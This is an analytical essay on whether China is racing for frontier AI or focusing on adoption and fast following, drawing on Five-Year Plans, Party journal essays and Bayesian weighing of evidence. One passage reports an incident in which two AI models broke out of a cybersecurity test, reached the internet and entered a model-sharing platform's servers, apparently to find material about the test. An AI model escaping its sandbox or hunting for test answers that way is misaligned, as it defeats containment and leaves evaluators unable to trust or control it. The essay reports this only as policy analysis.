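# Is China racing for the AI frontier, or adopting and imitating? How to read the evidence

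## The question, the competing readings and the actors

China is the only country besides the United States whose AI companies work close to the frontier, the capability level of the best existing models. Since 2017 its government's official goal has been to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Observers disagree about what that goal means in practice. Some see a race to build the most capable systems before American companies do. Others see a programme to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and offices. Others think China is following American laboratories closely and at low cost, and some doubt that it has a single strategy.

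Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government can spend heavily on AI without trying to reach AGI first.

### Why the question matters in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects US security, made AGI the subject of the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear government contracts, and the defense secretary would give AI goods a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to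 fill those orders ahead of others. All twelve members voted to approve the report.

Proposals to race for the AI frontier assume that a rival is also racing. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the everyday form of the argument: America should slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't unless China does too, and China will not. Thompson (2026) says in *How China Thinks About AI* that people who reason this way often begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

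Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument for racing more carefully in order to reject it. They identify four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other actor is already racing, or probably will. The last assumption is about present conduct, so it can be checked against budgets, data centres and policy documents in a way the others cannot.

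How much the fourth assumption matters depends on how dangerous racing is. The two authors express the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3 units of benefit; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so China's intentions make no difference to the American decision. Now suppose that racing brings dangers, such as losing control of the technology, that reduce its value by 1.5 units whether or not the rival races. Racing alone then yields 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint, while racing against a racer yields 0.5, which is still better than nothing. Each side's best choice is now to do what the other does, so anyone who thinks the race is dangerous but losing it worse needs to know what China is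 doing.

Some American strategists believe that even a small lead in AI could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to eventually take over AI research, after which progress would compound and the leader would pull further ahead. The leader could then develop weapons that neutralise an opponent's defences at little cost. In early December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, placed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, at the centre of the debate over American technology controls.

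The race argument also has a commercial history. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

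Both recent administrations used the argument too, for nearly opposite ends. Biden officials cited it to justify export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Trump officials cited it to justify spreading American hardware as widely as possible. A claim that serves so many purposes would probably circulate whether or not it was true, so its popularity in Washington is weak evidence about Beijing. The advocates' self-interest doesn't make the claim false either, and Transformer acknowledges that some of them are sincere. The critics are also a fairly small circle. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a leading sceptic of the race, co-wrote the research on which the Transformer article draws, so the two should not count as independent sources.

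### What "racing" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. People call China a racer because it wants to lead, because its leaders or engineers are thought to believe that AGI is near, because it spends heavily, or because its companies release models rapidly. Any of these can be true without the others.

China's wish to lead in AI is the easiest point to document and the least informative. The 2017 plan states it openly, but a country can lead in several ways. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing wants to be the dominant AI power but does not think this requires the most powerful model.

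Belief in AGI is a separate matter. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the industry slang "AGI-pilled" for people who expect AI to surpass humans across essentially all cognitive domains within years rather than decades, and think this justifies very large investments. An official may want Chinese firms to dominate the AI market without ever having considered this idea, while a scientist may believe it but have no budget to act on it.

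Spending can be measured, but the total doesn't show what the money is meant to achieve. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's sceptical voice points out that this is $28 billion a year, spread across chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and drones as well as AI models. America's four largest cloud companies have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026 alone. China is not outspending its rivals, but a poorer country could be trying as hard as it can to reach the frontier and still spend less.

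Chinese AI companies may rush out new models because they are worried about competitors in Hangzhou or Beijing, with little thought of those in San Francisco. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) contrasts this ferocious domestic competition with Washington's habit of citing the 2030 plan.

In the strict sense, racing means committing resources to reach the next level of capability before rivals do, even if that means sacrificing other goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race has a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Outsiders can look for signs of that sacrifice. In March 2023, the search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the general public. The Chinese government was then putting control of content ahead of speed. One episode from 2023 does not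 settle the government's priorities in 2026, but choices like this are the right kind of evidence for judging whether it is racing.

### Four readings

According to the racing reading, China is trying to reach the next level of AI, and eventually AGI, before the United States. The USCC's 2024 recommendation rests on this reading, and OpenAI has described China as determined to overtake America by 2030. Some people in China share it, or at least wish it were true. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or see its power decline, which would affect even its leverage over Taiwan. This appeal for China to race harder suggests that the academic finds the present effort inadequate. The reading looks stronger for companies than for the state. DeepSeek's founder says that the company's aim is AGI, and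 Thompson writes that experts are becoming less certain that China is not "AGI-pilled".

Those who emphasize adoption think the Chinese state mainly wants AI to be used. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers do not regard AGI as imminent, that the top leaders have not made it a national target, and that the government wants AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project and think the real race to AGI is between American companies. Jim VandeHei puts it more bluntly for a general audience in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), describing China as "obsessed with state control and adoption".

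Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gives a less tidy and probably more accurate account in the institution's *China is running multiple AI races*. He finds that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. He attributes this partly to policy and partly to necessity, since export controls and more limited funding keep Chinese firms from matching American computing power. To the extent that necessity explains the pattern, it is weaker evidence of what China would choose if it had more chips.

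Many foreign developers have also adopted leading Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The USCC now gives this much attention. Its paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) warned that controls on the chips used for training might not stop China from building AI advantages rooted in its factories and the data they generate. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole AI supply chain, from silicon wafers to models. The USCC had earlier called for a race to AGI, but it now describes a competition that extends beyond AGI.

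On the fast-following reading, Chinese laboratories stay shortly behind the leaders by reproducing what has been shown to work, at lower cost. The harshest account comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The main technique at issue is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Chan thinks distillation is only a partial explanation, because it has technical limits and because Chinese laboratories publish genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognise. Following can also be a division of labour. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs regard themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Chorzempa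 also thinks these labs are more serious about AGI than most people believe, which is compatible with letting others tackle the hard problems first.

The last reading rejects the question's premise that China acts as one. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thought China was racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. It judged the Skeptic the winner, above all on government policy, but said the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some founders dreamed of AGI, policymakers preferred practical results, and investors wavered. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, likewise prefers "managed pluralism" to the usual labels, such as "frugal innovation" and "self-reliance". This reading is the hardest to refute because almost any mixture of behaviour fits it. It is useful only if its proponents specify which actors want what, and what kind of central intervention would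 prove them wrong.

| Reading | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | The state or leading firms concentrate scarce chips and money on frontier training, and accept losses elsewhere | Everyday services get the chips while frontier labs go short |
| Adoption first | Officials set targets for the use of AI; subsidies go to users; firms compete on price | The state pays for very large training projects with no near-term use |
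| Fast following | Chinese models match American ones after a fairly steady delay, at lower cost | Chinese labs reach important capabilities first, or keep pace after losing access to American models |
| No single strategy | Ministries, regions and firms duplicate or obstruct one another's work | One authority moves chips and staff between firms and regions, and they comply |

The readings overlap. Some scholars think that China is pursuing AGI and adoption together, and a country short of chips might follow the leaders for some years so that it can race later. Each reading is most useful as a claim about a particular actor at a particular time.

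### Who acts for China

The most senior actors are Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the small Communist Party committee that sets national priorities. AI is one of their many concerns, alongside growth, employment and security. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Thompson's interviewees, says they now care about AI more than any other technology, but value it as an aid to many industries. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". A diplomat might say the same in the middle of a race, so the remark is weak evidence by itself.

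The State Council, China's cabinet, turns priorities into programmes. Its largest AI programme is AI+ (also AI Plus), which aims to get AI used across all sectors. Three agencies below the State Council matter most. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and influences large investments. It has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industries and sets technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and decides which chatbots the public may use. The duties of MIIT and the CAC conflict, since MIIT officials do well when companies deploy more AI, while CAC officials get in trouble when a chatbot discusses a forbidden subject.

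Official use of the term AGI shows how much a central priority can change as ministries and local governments take it up. After the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, MIIT included it in a funding round with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, while American companies were assembling clusters of many thousands. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own initiatives, and ChinaTalk found that these emphasised health care, urban management and self-driving cars. Provinces and cities compete for investment, and using a term that is in fashion with the central government helps them attract it.

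Companies have the engineers and most of the models. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei are large businesses that use AI to support their other products, whether cloud computing, advertising, phones or chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are younger laboratories built around their models. The companies' leaders have different views on AGI. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, while Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from it.

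Political scientists have long had a theory, called fragmented authoritarianism, of how policy emerges from so many actors. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed it in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of the country's energy decisions, including those on oil development and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces, many of which were equal in rank and so could not give one another orders. Officials had to bargain and build consensus, and policy came out slowly and in pieces. In this theory, a single party rules, but much of what the state does results from negotiation beneath it.

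If the theory holds for AI, a data centre in a poor province is weak evidence of what Xi wants, and his speeches are weak evidence of what the province will build. But the theory is nearly forty years old, and Xi has gathered much more power since 2012. In 2024 the USCC described his approach as centralised, top-down and reminiscent of the Mao era. Both accounts can be true, because bargaining matters less where the top leaders impose a choice. China's leaders did this for its nuclear weapons and first satellite, a programme that Xi likes to invoke, but ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that he had not applied the model to AGI.

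### How evidence separates the readings

A fact supports one reading over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. Almost any impressive Chinese achievement is consistent with racing, so how strongly it supports that reading depends on how surprising it would be if China were doing something else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives racing and fast following a 50% chance each, and then a Chinese company releases a very large model. If such a release is 80% likely when China is racing and 70% likely when it is fast following, the ratio of the two, about 1.14, measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by that ratio gives 1.14 to 1, so the probability of racing rises from 50% to 53%. Five such releases would raise it to about 66% if each were independent evidence. They rarely are, since companies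 copy one another's timing and methods, so the true gain would be smaller.

Discovering a secret national project to build AGI would be strong evidence that China is racing, but the failure to find one is only modest evidence against it. If the chance that such a project exists is 60% under racing and 2% under fast following, and outsiders would discover half of all such projects, then a confirmed discovery is 30 times as likely under racing (30% against 1%). It would raise an undecided reader's probability that China is racing from 50% to about 97%. Finding nothing would lower that probability only to 41%, because half of all real projects would stay hidden.

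Constraints complicate the test, because an actor's aims show most clearly where it has a real choice. Its abilities, large or small, are a poor guide to them. ChinaTalk's two debaters agreed that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips in early 2025. The Believer blamed export controls. If that is right, the absence of such clusters is about as likely under racing as under adoption, and so is almost no evidence for either. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, and had scattered them over many small sites. That is better evidence, because it concerns what people did with the chips they had.

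A report of a secret project is weaker evidence than the project itself, because the report may be false. If the numbers above hold and there is a 10% chance that a false report circulates whenever nobody has found a real project, hearing a report raises the undecided reader's estimate to 77% rather than 97%. If that chance is 30%, the estimate rises only to 62%.

Americans have raised false alarms about rivals' technology before, so the possibility is worth taking seriously. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and alarm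 in Washington helped a Pentagon computing programme win funding the following year. The Japanese project ended a decade later without producing the machines that Americans had feared. On the evidence made public since, Altman's 2017 warning also looks like a false alarm.

American estimates have also understated a rival's progress. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

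## What the central plans and Party texts say about AI

China's government sets out most of its AI policy in plans, "opinions" addressed to ministries and provinces, summaries of leaders' meetings, and essays in Party journals. These texts are mainly evidence of what the central government wants. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), has appeared in them since 2017. It literally means "general artificial intelligence", but some translators prefer the more modest "general-purpose AI".

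### From the 2017 plan to AI+

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, published in July 2017, set goals for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion by 2030. It set no target or date for general AI. The term appears in a list of basic research topics, in an item on mathematical models and theories.

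The Politburo adopted the term "general AI" on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a meeting mostly about the economy, it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The state media summary did not define the term. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, and one heading referred to large models "and other" general AI technologies. By that usage, general AI already existed and ChatGPT was an example.

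Xi gave fuller instructions on 25 April 2025 at a Politburo study session, where an expert lectures members and Xi then tells officials what to do. He admitted weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He also invoked the "new whole-of-nation system", the Party's name for pooling the resources of the state, companies and universities behind a national goal. That phrase would fit a race for the frontier, but in the same sentence Xi asked for an emphasis on applications, and the published summary did not mention general AI.

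In August 2025 the State Council issued policy opinions devoted to AI applications. They cover how to carry out "AI+", a slogan Premier Li Qiang had introduced in March 2024, in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. The main target is a penetration rate above 70% by 2027, and above 90% by 2030, for new smart devices, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and similar applications. The State Council did not specify whether these percentages refer to people, firms or devices, which makes progress hard to judge. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

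An official can meet such a target with models a year behind the frontier. The opinions also support basic research and exploring several technical paths, but they set no numerical targets for either. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other agencies added targets for manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in the sector, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 model applications for other firms to copy.

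In its October 2025 proposals for the next Five-Year Plan, the Party's Central Committee told the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI. The phrase suggests rivalry, but it referred to AI's industrial applications.

### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

A Five-Year Plan sets priorities for the whole government. The Central Committee proposes the broad outline, the State Council and its planners at the NDRC write the text, and the legislature approves it. The 15th plan, covering 2026 to 2030, appeared in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, he concludes that AI has gone from "a sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions.

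The count of AI mentions is good evidence that Chinese planners care more about AI than they did in 2021, but it does little to show whether they are racing or adopting. The 2021 plan came out before ChatGPT, so a government would have mentioned AI far more often in 2026 whether it was preparing to race or to put chatbots in hospitals. Changes in vocabulary raise the count too, because every use of the slogan "AI+" adds to it and planners now write "AI" where they might once have written "smart" or "digital". The count also gives equal weight to a budgeted programme and a passing reference.

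The content of the mentions is more informative. One clause covers general AI, and in it the government commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The translation is from *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. The planners also encourage work on agents, multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), embodied AI (which controls robots and other machines) and swarms of cooperating systems.

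Trivium China calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the same Chinese words appear among the research topics of the 2017 plan, so the claim is safer if limited to Five-Year Plans. Trivium reads the verb "explore" as a hedge. Officials may doubt that training ever larger models is the only route to general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The clause is too short to show which explanation is right.

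The premier's work report, which sets the government's tasks for the coming year, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, infers that general AI is important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report. Her inference is reasonable, though a work report has to cover many other subjects, including pensions and grain, and many long-term research goals never appear in one.

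Elsewhere the planners used much stronger language, calling for "extraordinary measures" to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology and for "decisive breakthroughs" in areas including chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. Chorzempa notes the military metaphors, such as storming fortified positions, and the talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. He finds the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also treats AI as crucial to strategic competition and calls for speeding up its development and spread.

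These passages are evidence that Beijing sees itself in a contest, but poor evidence of what it is trying to achieve. A government would need a secure supply of chips whether it wanted AI for its factories or was racing to AGI. One item in the plan, a provision on building "ultra-large" computing clusters, would be more necessary for a state racing to AGI, but according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, the government again commits only to exploring it.

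### Warnings from Xi and the Party journals

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should become a tool people can trust. He said governments should build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI always remains under human control. Yang (2026) quotes these passages in *构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a Fair and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance"), along with another in which Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI. Chinese officials commonly make that complaint about American technology controls.

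Little of this was new. Xi had called for the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems at the study session in April 2025. An expert committee under the science ministry had put the phrase about human control into a set of ethical norms in 2021, and Beijing used it in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xi gave the phrase more authority than an expert committee could by repeating it in Shanghai.

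Party writers were then insisting that AI is only a tool. Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"), published in June, includes an essay by Yang Jianlei. Yang writes that AI is still an extension of human labour and intellect, however fine the algorithms and however vast the computing clusters, and that it has no independent consciousness or values. Five weeks later *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, printed nearly the same sentence about labour and intellect in an essay by "Wen Ping", a pen name for commentaries. The similar wording probably reflects a shared line, so the two essays count as roughly one piece of evidence.

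Wen (2026), in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Be a Tool of Humans"), warns of dangers to human dignity and judgement. People might submit to an algorithm's output, or become mere data points for systems that allocate jobs and opportunities. Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews, corporate responsibility and public education as remedies, but does not discuss an AI that escapes control.

The subject soon reached *Qiushi*'s website, where Zhong (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?") on 24 July. The article discusses an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to a pupil who leaves the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.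 The article cites the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. It concludes that the risk is real but that refusing to develop AI is the wrong response. The warning is also a criticism of a rival, since Zhong blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

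In September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China was at the same time rejecting American appeals to slow AI development. By then, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were describing.

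An essay in *Qiushi* on 16 November went furthest, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

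English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for the idea that an AI able to improve itself would do so faster and faster. The usual Chinese translation is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), in which *baozha* means a detonation. *Qiushi* instead printed *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). Because *baofa* can describe an eruption or any sudden surge, some Chinese readers understood a looser "intelligence burst". The warning about AI's goals and human survival is clear under either reading, and it goes well beyond the June essay's assurance that AI has no values of its own.

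It is less clear what such a belief would lead the government to do. People who expect AI to become that powerful have a reason to want it first and a reason to fear whoever builds it. If China's leaders shared the essay's view, their position would resemble the dangerous version of the race, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. Refusing to slow down unless the other side does too fits that position, but it fits an adoption policy just as well, because a government that expects AI to raise productivity also has reason not to wait.

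### "General" or "general-purpose"?

Costigan argues for translating the phrase in the plan as "general-purpose AI". She reads "general" as describing the range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with human intelligence. Everyday Chinese usage supports her reading. Developers call a model that serves many purposes a *tongyong* model, to distinguish it from one made for banking or medicine. The ministries used the word in the same sense when they set their manufacturing targets.

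But Chinese speakers who do mean human-level AI normally use the same term. In 2026, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. In *China Daily*'s English version, he describes artificial general intelligence as a tool that "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence". He uses a different term for superintelligence, which would surpass that level.

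A second example is *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026) ("Unswervingly Exploring a Chinese Road to General AI"), Guangming Online's summary of an article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* by Tang Jie of Tsinghua University. Tang calls general AI the commanding height of future industries, admits that China still trails the international leaders, and asks the state to support exploration in a technological "no man's land". He plainly means something more ambitious than today's chatbots. He also helped found the AI company Zhipu, so he has a commercial interest in persuading officials to support general AI.

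Readers have to judge from context which sense of the term an official document uses. The modest translation works well for documents from 2023. The Politburo was reacting to ChatGPT, Beijing's city government listed large models as general AI, and MIIT used the term alongside funding for quite small data centres.

"General-purpose AI" works less well as a translation in the 2026 plan. If the planners meant that, they were proposing to explore routes to something that Chinese companies already sell and that they told every sector to use in the same plan. Translating the term as "AGI" avoids this problem. "General-purpose AI" still makes sense if "development paths" means ways of improving an existing technology, for example through alternatives to ever larger language models. Costigan writes of pathways "toward" general-purpose AI, which suggests a goal not yet reached, while Trivium China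 writes of paths "for" it, which could describe a technology already in use. Chinese often joins nouns without a preposition, so translators have to choose one.

"AGI" is therefore probably the better translation in 2026, though it was not in 2023. The difference matters for judging what officials believe is possible, but much less for judging whether China is racing, because a promise to explore paths to either goal commits the government to very little.

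### How specialists weigh an official text

Specialists look first at who issued a text. The Central Committee and the Politburo outrank the State Council, which outranks the ministries. A Five-Year Plan has the combined authority of the Party leadership, the cabinet and the legislature, so it is usually very general. Most of its clauses matter only if lower bodies act on them.

Since 2006, Five-Year Plans have divided their main targets into "binding" ones, for which the government holds officials responsible, and "anticipatory" ones, which it expects markets to achieve with some help. The plan for 2006 to 2010 set a binding target of cutting energy use per unit of output by about 20%. As the deadline approached, some local governments shut factories, and in 2010 Anping county in Hebei province cut electricity to homes, traffic lights and a hospital. The general AI clause doesn't put that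 kind of pressure on local officials.

The 2017 plan and the AI+ opinions each led to more specific targets within five months. After the 2017 plan, MIIT issued a three-year action plan with targets as specific as 96% average accuracy in recognising Chinese speech. The AI+ opinions led to the numerical targets for manufacturing. A comparable document on general AI would specify which agencies were responsible, what they had to deliver and by when.

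A vague clause in the plan can change what companies do if someone pays for the change, so the financial incentives are often more informative than the wording. Charles Sun of Yale explains in DigiChina how the plan's general phrases work through prices. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts, which would give companies that follow the state's wishes a better chance of a sale. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the planners had finished the text, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics", and it is unclear how much of it officials will carry out.

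Officials also decide which instructions to take seriously based on their career prospects. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that Chinese provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that ties to powerful leaders explained rank among Central Committee members and that economic growth did not. In either case, an ambitious official will attend to what superiors measure or visibly care about. A governor can report a rising number of AI applications every year much more easily than progress in exploring paths to general AI.

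By these standards, the general AI clause ranks very high but contains no figure, deadline, budget or responsible agency. AI+ ranks high enough and also has targets, ministries and sector plans. The difference supports the view that the central government's main policy is adoption. It does not show that officials have ruled out a later push for AGI, since states often study a technology before they decide to build it.

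*Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, has to be read differently because its essays are not orders. It often opens with an article by Xi, and his articles carry the most weight. A minister's signed essay indicates at least what that minister wants the Party to hear. Trivium China (2026) reported, for example, that in April 2026 Minister of State Security Chen Yixin used the journal to warn about foreign subversion, great-power technology contests and the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Commentaries under pen names usually convey an editorial line, while outside scholars mostly express their own views.

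Newspapers also print opinions that the government has not adopted. In an interview with *People's Daily* (2026), reprinted on the website Huanqiu, Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly and secure the foundations of safety than to rush into catastrophe. No Chinese ministry has slowed AI development as a result. *China Daily* added a notice that the interview did not necessarily represent its views.

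The November essay in *Qiushi* is somewhere between an expert's opinion and a policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some may read it as the journal's own view. It appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI, so its editors may have been preparing readers for talks with the Americans. The essay does show that it is now acceptable for a Party author to discuss human extinction in the journal. It would be stronger evidence of policy if Xi repeated the point, or if regulators began to require tests for self-improvement before a company could train or release a model.

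### Could China race without saying so?

This reading of the plans assumes that the government writes down what it intends. A state that hoped to reach AGI first might not say so, since an announcement would invite tighter American export controls and a larger American effort. Adoption would then be an ideal policy to state publicly, because it is popular abroad and the data centres it justifies could later be used to develop AGI.

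Chinese planners have kept programmes out of public documents before. In 2006 the State Council announced sixteen major science and engineering projects but named only thirteen. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that set targets for the country's share of high-technology markets, attracted so much American criticism in 2018 that officials stopped mentioning it. The premier left it out of the 2019 work report, but much of the underlying policy continued. The absence of AGI from a work report is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the government isn't pursuing it.

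But a large race for the frontier would be hard to run in secret, because the leadership would have to tell the bureaucracy what to do. Provinces would have to provide land and electricity, banks would have to lend, and companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers. Officials who didn't know about the goal would keep following the published plans, and would compete with the secret project for chips, engineers and power.

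The government could tell them in classified documents. It did so for the atomic bomb, which it tested in October 1964. A committee under Premier Zhou Enlai coordinated work across 26 ministries and 20 provinces, and hundreds of factories and institutes took part. Yet American satellites photographed the test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced more than two weeks beforehand that a Chinese test might be near. The state owned nearly every organisation involved in the bomb, whereas today's leading AI developers include private companies, some with outside shareholders, and their engineers change jobs and publish papers.

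A big project's physical needs would reveal it even if nobody talked. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work. Power lines and cooling equipment on that scale are visible from above. An observer might still mistake the cluster's purpose, since one built to train a frontier model looks much like one built to run chatbots.

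None of this works well for detecting a small secret project. A project with 300 researchers and 10,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts and could fit inside an existing data centre. The leadership could brief a few dozen officials, pay from a classified budget and leave every published plan unchanged. If outsiders had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering such a project, finding nothing would be almost uninformative. On the invented odds used earlier (a 60% chance that a racing state runs a secret project and a 2% chance that a fast follower does), finding nothing would lower an undecided reader's estimate that China is racing only from 50% to about 48.5%.

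American companies train their models with far more chips, so a team with 10,000 would need a much more efficient method to overtake them. A government that funded such a team would be spending relatively little on the chance of finding one. That is not racing in the strict sense, because the government would give up almost nothing else to fund it. If the team succeeded and the government wanted to expand the project quickly, it would again face the problem of a large race, because it would need more chips, more power and more people who knew what they were for.

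Researchers' behavior might provide an early clue to a hidden race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If several of China's best-known AI scientists stopped publishing at about the same time and left their companies for posts that nobody would describe, that would be stronger evidence of a hidden race than any clause in the Five-Year Plan. A published order giving one central body the power to take chips from companies for a general AI project would be comparable evidence.

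## How widely AI is used in China

Chinese officials regularly publish results for AI+, and the results look very good. *China Focus* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 1 December, gives an NDRC figure of more than 80% for AI's overall penetration in the country's key industries. The adoption policy is succeeding if this means that four in five firms in those industries depend on AI in their daily work, but it has hardly begun if they have merely tried a chatbot.

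### What the official figures count

Xinhua doesn't list the key industries or explain what penetration means. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's innovation department, had already given the same "over 80%" figure on 7 July, also without a definition, according to Zhu and Zhang (2026) in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* ("China's AI-Related Industries to Grow More Than 30% This Year"). The December report is therefore not evidence of growth since the summer. The NDRC also coordinates AI+, so it is assessing its own programme.

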